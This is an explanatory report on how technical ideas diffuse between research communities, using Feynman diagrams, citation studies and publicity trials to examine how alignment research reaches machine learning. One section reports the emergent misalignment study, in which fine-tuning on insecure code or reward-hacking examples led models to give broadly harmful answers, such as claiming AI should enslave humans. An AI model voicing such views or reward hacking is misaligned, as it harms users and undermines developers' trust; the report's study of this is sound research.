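# How technical ideas spread between research communities, and what this means for AI safety research

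## What it means for an idea to reach another field

In the study of science, diffusion is the spread of an idea from the researchers who introduced it to others who take it up. Ideas do not spread automatically, because researchers work in communities with their own problems, methods, vocabulary and places of publication. A result that everyone in one community knows may mean nothing to people in another. This matters in artificial intelligence, where a fairly small community studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, while a much larger one develops most of the methods for building them. If the larger community never takes up the smaller one's findings, those findings may do little good.

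### Two research communities

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is one part of AI safety, a field whose boundaries are unsettled. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simple view, on which AI safety consists of all and only the projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, fits badly with how the field's researchers and organisations talk.

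Alignment research developed largely outside computer science departments. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community, and from about 2015 also on the Agent Foundations Forum, a narrower technical site. Its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, opened in October 2018. According to the reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the founders wanted a place where the field's leading researchers could talk to one another and newcomers could get started.

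AI safety's links with academic computer science multiplied in the mid-2010s. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), this was also when AI safety became a formal field, with alignment as its first focus. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates two of these links to 2016: the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which stated safety problems in machine-learning terms, and the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a field that still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger ones.

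Those larger conferences, including the well-known NeurIPS and ICML, belong to mainstream machine learning, where most researchers do not work on alignment. They select papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission and judge whether to accept it. Because this takes months, authors commonly also post a preprint, a version anyone can read before the reviewers have decided, usually on the server arXiv.

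The two communities differ more in who judges the work than in how fast it spreads. Mainstream researchers move quickly too. Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. A conference reviewer may not know the authors, but a writer who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, mentions the same reliance on trust and reputation, along with close networks and shared jargon.

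David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written about the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine-learning venues. They already work with everyone they want to talk to; they don't know how to write such papers; they are too busy, and nobody wants to. Only the last of these has anything to do with time. (Transformer, which retells this, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also pays for a good part of the alignment field. The criticism comes from close by.)

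AI ethics, like machine learning, is a neighbour of alignment. It grew out of work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a gap between alignment and AI ethics, which in many cases had never substantively interacted.

### Five stages of adoption

When people say that an alignment idea has reached machine learning, they could mean any of five things. Machine learning researchers may have heard of the idea, or they may cite it. They may use it in their own research, which is adoption in the strict sense. They may build on it by extending or changing it. Or they may adopt its purpose, and work on the problem for the same reason as the people who proposed the idea.

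An idea reaches researchers in the weakest sense when they have heard of it, even if they want nothing to do with it. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI professor, recalls a period early in the rise of large language models when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* provides an example of citing. In a passage that introduces AI safety, it cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show that the young field has prominent endorsers. The passage does not use any of their methods.

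The clearest example of use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post whose author compiled 323 documented events in the field's history, traces the method from *Concrete Problems* through a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues to its current status as standard practice in machine learning.

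It is harder to tell when one field has built on another's idea. Mechanistic interpretability studies which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, and the *Genealogy* dates its start as a safety direction to 2020. Some academic researchers in natural language processing have since embraced it, partly because students wanted advisers, according to a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe that *Transformer* quotes. But other language researchers complain that the newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods that natural language processing already had, so it is unclear which field is building on the other.

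Researchers can also adopt the purpose behind another field's work. Yoshua Bengio, who made his name in deep learning and not in alignment, took on the alignment field's worry about AI as well as its research topic. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, an organisation that works on a non-agent form of AI called "Scientist AI".

"Stage" is a loose word here, because people can skip stages or take them out of order. A doctoral student can run RLHF from a software library without knowing where it came from. *Diary of a Doomer* describes established professors who, from 2021 on, arrived worried about human extinction and asked what they should do, so they had the purpose before they had any method. It also says that most of the AI researchers who had come to alignment shortly before did so because its methods were useful for language models, and did not seriously engage with the worry about extinction.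 This is one participant's memory, but it shows how a single word such as "uptake" can hide the difference between adopting a field's methods and adopting its purpose.

### A test case: Feynman diagrams

Historians have reconstructed the spread of Feynman diagrams among physicists almost person by person. In the late 1940s, physicists were struggling to calculate with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrically charged particles. They approximated their answers with a series of corrections, but most of the terms came out infinite. The infinities cancel if the terms are grouped correctly, but the number of terms grows quickly, from about ten in a second-order calculation to nearly a thousand in an eighth-order one. Richard Feynman drew particle interactions as simple diagrams, and Freeman Dyson showed how to use them to organize the whole series, so that physicists could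 find and cancel the infinities at any order.

In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) estimated how many physicists used Feynman diagrams at each date, so that they could fit models from epidemiology to the curve. They counted authors by hand, page by page, in the main physics research journal of each of three countries, covering 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. They wrote that "no citation search or even keyword search would suffice". In the early years authors often cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s many used the diagrams without necessarily citing either man.

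Within a few years of the founding papers on Feynman diagrams, some papers cited them without using the diagrams, and others used the diagrams without citing them. Some physicists also knew about the diagrams but seldom used them. Julian Schwinger had his own method without diagrams, and his graduate students at Harvard learned something about the diagrams but made little use of them in their dissertations. Later in the 1950s, physicists carried the diagrams into solid-state physics, which extended their uses.

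Later users of Feynman's diagrams did not need to be working on his original problem, and it would be odd to call the diagrams less successful for that reason. A method of calculation is useful for any calculation that requires it. The parallel with alignment is weaker here, because many alignment researchers want their methods to spread in order to bring about one particular outcome. A method adopted by people who don't share that concern may or may not help bring it about.

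The hand count also has weaknesses. Bettencourt and colleagues counted anyone who used or discussed the diagrams in print as an adopter, so the count could include authors who only discussed them, and it missed physicists who used them but never published. The number of users also grew so fast that counting by hand became impractical after the first several years.

### What citation counts can and cannot measure

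If citations stopped reflecting use this quickly in physics, a citation count for an alignment paper could overstate or understate how much the paper is used. Later research gives some idea of how large the error is.

A citation often reflects little influence on the citing paper. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors across academic fields how much particular references, 17,154 in total, had influenced the research choices in their papers. For 54 per cent of the references, the answer was "minor" or "very minor", and "very minor" meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. Highly cited references tended to have more influence. The estimated chance that a reference had shaped a core part of the citing paper, or had motivated all of it, was 6.2 per cent for a reference with one citation, 15.6 per cent for one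 with 1,000 and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000.

Authors may overstate their own originality in a survey like this, but researchers who classify citations by reading the text around them reach a similar result. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) reviews studies of this kind, which found that most citations are non-influential. One of those studies called a citation important if the citing paper used or extended the earlier work, and incidental if it appeared in the related-work section or served only for comparison.

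Citation counts can also understate an idea's reach, and this error grows as the idea succeeds. Once everybody knows a discovery, researchers stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured this in physics. They ran a statistical model on the passages in which papers cite earlier work, to find catchphrases that point clearly to particular founding papers, such as "quantum discord". They then looked for papers that use a catchphrase without citing any of its founding papers. On average they found 0.98 of these hidden citations for every explicit one. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the figure was 8.8. The probability that a paper naming an idea also cites its source drops by roughly 20 per cent over twenty years, and it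 is lowest for the ideas that physicists mention most. The study found largely the same patterns in computer science, where the catchphrases included "deep RL" (reinforcement learning with deep neural networks).

Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional, and their method can only detect ideas that have acquired a distinctive name. A more important limitation for this report is that a paper can name an idea without using it. A hidden citation is good evidence that a paper's authors have heard of an idea, but somebody still has to read the paper to learn whether they used it, as the people who counted Feynman diagrams did.

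Suppose an alignment paper has 1,000 citations. At the survey's rate, the paper would have shaped the core of about 156 of the works that cite it. At the ratio from physics, about 980 more papers would name its idea without citing it, and an unknown share of those would use it. Neither rate comes from alignment research, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the citation count is only loosely related to the number of users.

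Citations can overstate how much an idea is used while it is new, and they tend to understate it once the idea is ordinary. The citation curve may then stay flat while use grows rapidly. The 2017 paper behind RLHF is a likely example, since an engineer who regards the method as standard has little reason to cite the paper.

Neither kind of count measures why researchers use an idea. Researchers at one laboratory may apply RLHF because they fear catastrophe, while those at another may want to make a chatbot more agreeable, and their methods sections could be identical. To learn their reasons, one would have to ask them or watch what they work on next.

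### Competing accounts of the spread

Researchers disagree about what leads people who have heard of an idea to use it, or to care about it. Some think ideas spread through papers and publicity, when people can read about them and have some reason to look. Others think people mostly learn a technique from someone who already knows it, through teaching, conversation or joint work. A more institutional explanation is that ideas spread through hiring, funding, training programmes and conferences, which determine who works on what and who meets whom. Some writers think the main obstacle is comprehension, because communities that state their problems in different basic concepts can read each other's papers without being able to apply them. Others think researchers take whatever helps with the problems they already have and leave the rest.

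These accounts are compatible. Publicity might be enough to make an idea known but do almost nothing to teach anyone to apply it. A single episode can also have several causes. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the fast spread of Feynman diagrams in Japan to similar methods that Japanese physicists had already developed, and to new institutions that helped them get foreign research. They attribute the late and slow spread in the Soviet Union to Cold War isolation and institutional resistance. They add that in the early years the technique almost always spread through personal contact between physicists.

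## Spread through papers and publicity

The simplest explanation of why an idea stays inside one research community is that nobody outside has seen it. On this account, a result spreads when its authors publish it where other researchers will come across it. If an alignment researcher posts a finding only on a specialist forum, people who search Google Scholar and read conference proceedings are unlikely to see it, even though the page is public.

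The account assumes that readers find the work, can use the text and signals such as the journal's name to judge whether it is sound and worth their time, and can reproduce the result from the paper without asking its authors. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because some research skill is tacit, meaning that writing does not fully convey it. The effect of visibility is easier to test, because an experimenter can publicise some papers and leave similar ones alone.

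### Trials of promotion on Twitter

Papers that people tweet about more also tend to get more citations. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in 1,599 articles from twenty ecology journals. But a striking result might attract both tweets and citations, without either causing the other.

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) used their own accounts to test whether tweets cause citations. The eleven life scientists averaged about 15,000 followers, far more than most scientists have. Each of them took one journal. Ten times, about a month apart, a coordinator picked five new articles from that journal at random, and the scientist tweeted one but not the other four, which gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. The tweets looked like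 the scientists' usual ones, with a short summary, a picture and a link, and their followers did not know about the experiment.

In the five journals with download records, readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after, and then the effect faded. After three years, the tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations in Google Scholar and the controls 12.0, a difference of 12 per cent. In Web of Science, a more selective database, the difference was 7 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.157 and 0.258).

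Tweeting might still affect citations by an amount too small for this study to detect. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a true effect of 12 per cent, and at least 770 to detect one of 7 per cent. A single tweet also brings a paper little attention, since each produced only about 18 clicks through to the paper. A commentator quoted by Chemistry World thought that many people tweeting about a paper might raise its citations more, though he still expected a modest effect.

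Heavier promotion had mixed results in the earlier trials that Branch and colleagues review. The headache journal *Cephalalgia* promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics, and posts on Reddit, YouTube and other sites. After two years, these papers had between 11 and 19 per cent more citations than 24 controls, depending on the database, and the smallest of these differences was not statistically significant. In a trial of 694 cardiology articles, the promoted ones got 12 per cent more citations, but they were also free to read for a day, and the difference is not significant once the analysis accounts for how widely citation counts vary. Thoracic surgery researchers reported a much larger effect, with citations rising by 3.1 for tweeted articles and 0.7 for controls after a year. A critic reanalysed their data and found no benefit, but the researchers stand by their result.

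Two further trials found no benefit for citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covered 177 articles, about half of which the journal promoted with a single post. After two years, the promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09, a difference that could easily be chance. The promoted articles did not get more downloads either. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 articles and found that promotion raised the score for online attention, but not citations or the number of people who saved the article in the reference manager Mendeley.

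Apart from the disputed surgical trial, these estimates are all about 20 per cent or lower. A gain of that size would be worthwhile for an author, but it is far too small to explain why one community uses an idea and another has never heard of it. The trials also measure only citations, and most citations reflect little influence on the citing paper.

### A trial with Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested a different kind of visibility by putting explanations of scientific topics on Wikipedia, where chemists would find them when looking something up. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on topics from graduate chemistry courses that Wikipedia did not yet cover, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. The researchers uploaded a random half, nearly all in January 2015, and held back the rest as controls.

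They then measured whether the language of chemistry journals moved towards the uploaded articles. Their measure, cosine similarity, is high when two texts use the same distinctive words in similar proportions. For each Wikipedia article, they compared papers from the six months before it went up with papers from a six-month period that began three months after. Scientific language drifts anyway, so they used the unpublished articles as controls. The journals' similarity to the unpublished articles fell by 0.077 percentage points, while their similarity to the uploaded ones rose by 0.041. The difference, about 0.12 points, is the estimated effect of being on Wikipedia. According to the researchers' simulations, it corresponds to a change in about one meaningful word in 830.

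This effect is tiny for any single paper, but it is statistically significant and spread over a large literature. The roughly 887,000 comparisons behind it all depend on the same 43 articles, so the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. Thompson and Hanley also ran a second wave with 45 econometrics articles, but too few people read them to provide much evidence for or against the effect.

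Thompson and Hanley found that the wording changed in the introductions, results and conclusions of chemistry papers, but found no significant change in the methods sections. They conclude that chemists use Wikipedia much as they use a review article, to see how their work relates to the rest of the field. They don't rule out an influence on experiments, because chemists had probably planned most of the experiments in these papers before the Wikipedia articles went up. So the trial shows that visibility can change how scientists write about a subject, but not whether it leads them to adopt a method.

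The effect was clearest in papers from the richest countries, where scientists can already read most journals. This fits badly with the idea that access is the main barrier, but the estimates for poorer countries rest on far fewer papers, so the contrast is uncertain. Thompson and Hanley suggest that readers may need access to the journals that Wikipedia cites, or that the topics were more relevant to chemists in rich countries because they came from courses at leading American and British universities.

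The Wikipedia trial looks more favourable to publicity than the Twitter trials, but part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. A measure based on wording can detect influences that never lead to a citation. Thompson and Hanley also counted citations to the papers that their Wikipedia articles referred to. Papers cited in the uploaded articles gained about 21 per cent more citations than those cited in the controls, but this difference was not significant. Other versions of their analysis gave firmer results, though they call the evidence on citations suggestive and not conclusive. When researchers count citations, both kinds of trial show a possible gain that is hard to distinguish from chance.

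The two kinds of publicity also differ in several ways. The uploaded Wikipedia articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month and stayed online. People usually open an encyclopaedia when they want to know about a topic, whereas a tweet reaches them while they are busy with something else. A Wikipedia article also explains the idea, while a tweet mostly announces that a paper exists. The chemistry topics came from established courses, so readers had little reason to doubt them, but the tweeted papers were new. Nobody has varied these features separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

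### How laboratories learned to build GPT-3

Publication played a much larger part in the spread of large language models. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. It did not release the trained parameters, known as weights, so other laboratories had to train their own model to get a comparable one. Four months earlier, its researchers had published a paper on "scaling laws", showing that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Readers of both papers knew roughly what to build and had good reason to expect it to work.

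Other developers soon built similar models. The South Korean company Naver announced one in 2021, about a year after GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google followed with larger ones. Most of these developers changed GPT-3's size, language or training method instead of copying it exactly, partly because a new result attracts more attention than a replication. This incremental research produced nine comparable models before May 2022, when Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3.

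Publicity helped ideas spread by giving laboratories a reason to spend money on them. DeepMind had begun work on predecessors of its model Gopher before GPT-3 appeared, but Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, has said that GPT-3 added an organisational push to scale up. The visibility account explains this well, since DeepMind's researchers scaled up after learning from public documents that it was possible and worth doing.

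The laboratories that succeeded were unusually well prepared, however. They had machine learning researchers who could follow the method, and engineers who could split a training run across many chips and fix it when it failed. Iulia Turc, who worked on language models at Google, has pointed out that designing a model is very different from scaling it, and that industry had the better engineers. The laboratories also had millions of dollars to spend on computing.

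EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, could read the same papers. It could not get enough chips, so it trained a model with 20 billion parameters instead. A typical university group lacked both the chips and the engineers. The published papers were enough only for laboratories that could fill in what the papers left out.

### Forum posts and arXiv

Alignment researchers disagree about how much effort they should put into making their own work visible. Some want more LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum posts to go on arXiv as well. An arXiv preprint appears in Google Scholar searches and can accumulate citations there, which attract more readers. Those readers might build on the work or point out mistakes that the alignment community has missed. If a post already looks like a paper, submitting it may take less than an hour.

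In his post *Publish or perish*, Krueger goes further and urges safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine-learning venues. Some of them already work with everyone they want to talk to, but he replies that they don't know who else could contribute. He proposes that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. He also suspects that staying out of academic venues protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to talk to them. A commenter objected that a newcomer only has to follow a link to the forum, but Krueger is thinking of people who would never look for the link.

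The main objection to turning forum posts into papers is the time it takes. Issa Rice and David Manheim turned a post about agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research, into an arXiv paper. Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion and Manheim spent at least another 20, while the original post had probably taken fewer than 20 to write. Manheim thought that much of this work, such as adding figures and citations, had improved the paper. ArXiv may also reject a submission. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda submitted a post on grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training data and only much later learns to generalise. The moderators rejected it, saying it was a blog post, and then rejected a properly typeset version as well.

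The other objection is that peer review is slow. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, called waiting for it "an insane slowdown" compared with getting criticism in the comments. This is a good argument against relying on journals and conferences, but it hardly applies to preprints. Quick forum comments also won't catch a mistake that is obvious only to specialists who never visit the forum.

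A more fundamental objection is that papers may be a poor way to get attention. Another commenter, who works on alignment and neuroscience, feared that writing conference papers could halve the amount of real research on some projects. The commenter believed that writing accessible posts and contacting neuroscientists directly had reached far more of them than journal articles would have in the same time. Authors of peer-reviewed papers had sometimes told the commenter that, apart from collaborators and referees, the commenter might be the first person to read their paper closely. A third participant replied that few researchers approach people so actively, and that most would find it easier to write a paper. This participant also argued that researchers publish too little because most of the benefit goes to others.

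Neither side has measured how many readers a post gains by becoming a paper. But some anecdotal evidence suggests that people who see a post may still be unable or unwilling to judge it. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, and described their typical reaction as "never heard of the author, I assume there is a reason for that". Others could not connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to say whether it was wrong. A paper in a familiar format might have fared better, partly because the argument would have been easier to check and partly because the format would have signalled that the author was serious.

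### Emergent misalignment from preprint to journal

One recent alignment result reached a wide audience, and its publication history shows roughly how. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then started to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

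Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in a 2025 preprint, *Emergent Misalignment*. By 25 February 2025, the software developer Simon Willison had quoted its abstract on his blog. News of the result had thus reached software developers, who are mostly outside the alignment community, though the quotation shows only that Willison found it interesting.

Other researchers soon built on the result, before it appeared in a journal. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes several of these follow-up studies. Some researchers had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, with misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Others had found it after training on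 subtly harmful legal and security advice, or on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well in training.

*Nature* received the article on 18 April 2025, accepted it on 19 November and published it on 14 January 2026, nearly eleven months after Willison's post. The publisher issued a press release, which Scimex carried on its *EXPERT REACTION* page, and Science Media Centre Spain published comments by Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid. He discussed the finding as an outside expert, which counts as attention from another field but not as adoption.

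Later work also reached the machine-learning conference ICLR. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* introduced training data that produces the effect more consistently, and investigated why models learn general bad behaviour when they could learn only the narrow task. It also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the original result. A finding that surprises specialists is likely to attract attention wherever it appears, so its success is weaker evidence of the venue's effect than it may seem.

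This history supports the visibility account up to a point. Other researchers could read the preprint, understand its claim in a sentence and try it with skills many already had. They didn't need to wait for peer review, so the delay at *Nature* did not stop the idea from spreading. It is harder to show how far the result travelled between communities, because alignment researchers also read one another's preprints and some of the quick follow-up may have come from them. The original team included people at the University of Toronto and Warsaw University of Technology as well as at safety organisations, so some outside researchers could have heard about the result from a colleague.

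### What the visibility account predicts

If low visibility is the main obstacle, better venues and more publicity should be enough to widen engagement with alignment research. More machine learning researchers should then cite a result when its authors move it from a forum to arXiv or a conference without changing its content. If the result includes a usable method, more of them should also use that method, including people who have never met the authors or anyone who works with them.

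Exposure should also help different kinds of work about equally. A theoretical argument in unfamiliar terms should benefit about as much as an experiment that any laboratory can repeat in a few days. If the experiment benefits much more, then readers needed something besides exposure to the paper to take up the argument.

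## Spread through teaching and collaboration

A paper may not be enough for readers to use an idea; they may also need help from someone who already uses it. If so, a technique spreads by personal contact, through teaching, conversation or joint work. People can still learn from papers that the technique exists and whom to ask about it, but the number of users can grow only as fast as existing users can teach.

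The account relies on tacit knowledge, the part of research skill that people can't learn from written instructions alone. The familiar example is riding a bicycle, which a child can't learn just by reading a manual. Less obviously, a physicist with a doctorate, a well-equipped laboratory and the relevant articles could also lack the skill their research requires.

### Copying the TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. The TEA laser works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one to work in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment for a TEA laser cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

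In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the technique by whether its laser worked.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with laboratories that had a working laser, and often had to ask for more help when their first attempt failed.

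Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the documents left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor to store charge. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the lead to the top electrode is too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a changing current) stops the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. The diagram is correct, but it shows only which parts connect, not how far apart they are.

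The experts could not have written all this down, because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found the shape impossible to make. But another laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the lack of co-operation over this one part had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

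Knowing the facts about the laser was not enough to teach someone else to build it. Two interviewees tried to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had a working laser.

The trouble came partly from tacit knowledge and partly from competition between the university laboratories. They let visitors in and answered their questions, but some volunteered nothing, so visitors left without whatever they did not know to ask about. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that published articles gave enough detail to prove the achievement but not enough for anyone to repeat it. More candid papers might have made some of the visits unnecessary. Collins found one unusually thorough article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow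 it first telephoned its authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

Collins also acknowledged that his case suited his argument unusually well. The technique was new, so nobody had learned the skill as a student. It was also experimental, so much of the skill was visible in the hardware. A purely theoretical technique might be easier to learn from print.

### How physicists learned Feynman diagrams

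Hardly anyone learned Feynman diagrams by reading, even though the diagrams require only pencil and paper. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005), the historian David Kaiser used letters, lecture notes, publications and interviews to reconstruct how they spread.

Richard Feynman presented the diagrams in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists. He spoke late in the day, after a very long lecture by Julian Schwinger, and his listeners kept interrupting to ask what rules the drawings followed. The confusion continued after the meeting. Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the subject, repeatedly asked him for coaching. Robert Marshak of Rochester could not use the diagrams and had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him.

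Freeman Dyson then provided the missing instructions in two articles. He had spent much of 1948 talking with Feynman, including on a drive across the country, and had talked at length with Schwinger at a summer school. His articles derived Feynman's diagrams from first principles and gave step-by-step rules for drawing them and turning them into equations. Both appeared months before Feynman's own papers. But clear instructions in a leading journal were not enough for physicists everywhere to start using the diagrams.

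Kaiser thinks that Dyson's teaching mattered more than his articles. In the autumn of 1948 Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the new director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was taking on more young theorists for postdoctoral stays of about two years (60 per cent more in 1948–49, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2020). Their office building was not ready, so Dyson and eleven other junior theorists worked in a single room for much of that autumn. He taught them the diagrams and organised joint calculations. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, later calculated the electron's magnetic moment to six decimal places and thanked Dyson for "much helpful discussion".

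The postdocs then took jobs at other universities and taught their own students. In the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, 114 authors used the diagrams between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton postdocs and the students and colleagues they trained submitted more than four-fifths of these articles. Most of the 114 had learned from Dyson or one of his pupils, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in the three countries they studied where physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone.

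More than 80 per cent of the American authors were still graduate students or postdocs when they began to use the diagrams. Most of the others were young instructors or assistant professors, less than seven years past their doctorates. The authors were young partly because many young people were entering the field, with American graduate enrolment in physics doubling about every six years in this period. Kaiser's article does not give the share of all theorists who were in training at the time, so we cannot judge how much this growth explains. He does say that older physicists simply did not "re-tool".

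### Treating an idea as an infection

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues tried to describe this growth with the equations that epidemiologists use for infectious disease. Their simplest model puts every physicist in one of three groups. Susceptible physicists (S) could take up the diagrams but have not yet, adopters (I, for "infected") use them, and recovered physicists (R) have stopped. N is the size of the community.

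Suppose that one adopter would convert β people a year if everyone they met were susceptible. In practice only a fraction S/N of the people they meet are susceptible, so each adopter converts βS/N people a year, and all I adopters together convert βSI/N. Some adopters also stop. Each year a fraction γ of them lose interest and a fraction μ leave the field. The number of adopters therefore changes at the rate

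dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I.

At the beginning nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − γ − μ)I.

The idea spreads if β is larger than γ + μ, and dies out if it is smaller. Another way to reach the same condition is to follow a single adopter. People who stop at a combined rate of γ + μ per year remain adopters for 1/(γ + μ) years on average. Someone who converts β people a year for that long converts this many in total:

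R₀ = β/(γ + μ).

The basic reproductive number is the average number of new adopters that one adopter produces in a community where nobody else has the idea yet. When it is above 1, adopters on average more than replace themselves.

For the United States the best-fitting values were β = 0.534, γ = 0.0085 and μ = 0.036. An adopter converted about one person every two years. The rates at which people stopped using the diagrams, γ and μ, add up to 0.0445, so an adopter used them for about 22 years on average, and R₀ comes to about 12. R₀ is large because adopters kept using the diagrams for so long, not because they converted others especially quickly.

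One should not lean on the number 12. Bettencourt and colleagues also generated a large collection of parameter values that fitted the data nearly as well, and across that collection R₀ averaged only 6.8, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The reason for the gap is that the American data cover six years, while R₀ depends on how long a career with the diagrams lasts. The best-fitting rates imply 22 years and the average rates about nine, and nobody could have observed either in a six-year record. (Feynman himself was working almost entirely on superfluidity by 1953.)

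The speed of the diagrams' early spread is much more certain than R₀, the number of people each user would eventually convert. The growth rate β − γ − μ is 0.49 per year with the best-fitting values and 0.56 with the averages. In a community with plenty of susceptible people, the number of adopters would double in about 17 months at the first rate and 15 at the second.

### Apprentices and sceptics

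In the simplest model, a physicist becomes an adopter as soon as they are converted, which is wrong for a technique that takes months or years to learn. The SEI model therefore adds a group of learners, E for "exposed", between the susceptible people and the adopters. It also drops the recovered group. The SEIZ model adds sceptics, Z, who compete with adopters for susceptible people. A sceptic may put people off the idea or unintentionally make them curious enough to start learning it. Learners in this model also become adopters faster if they have further contact with adopters.

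Bettencourt and colleagues measured each model's error as the average gap between the number of adopters it predicted and the number they counted. The last column gives the American value of R₀, followed in brackets by the average over the larger collection of parameter values.

| Model | Error, United States | Error, Japan | Error, Soviet Union | R₀, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR (no learners or sceptics) | 2.82 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 12.0 (6.8) |
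| SEI (learners) | 1.96 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 37.7 (23.2) |
| SEIZ (learners and sceptics) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.44 | 18.4 (15.0) |

The American error falls by almost half from the simplest model to the fullest, but the Soviet error barely changes. Adding learners is a real improvement, because the SIR and SEI models both have seven adjustable values. The SEIZ model has twelve, so it would probably fit a short curve more closely even if sceptics didn't matter. Some of its fitted values for the American data also lie close to the limits the researchers set, which suggests that the data did not determine them precisely.

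The better models also give different values of R₀. Depending on the model and the method of estimation, one American user of Feynman diagrams would eventually have led about 7 to 38 others to use them. Japan has the highest R₀ in every model, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the estimates.

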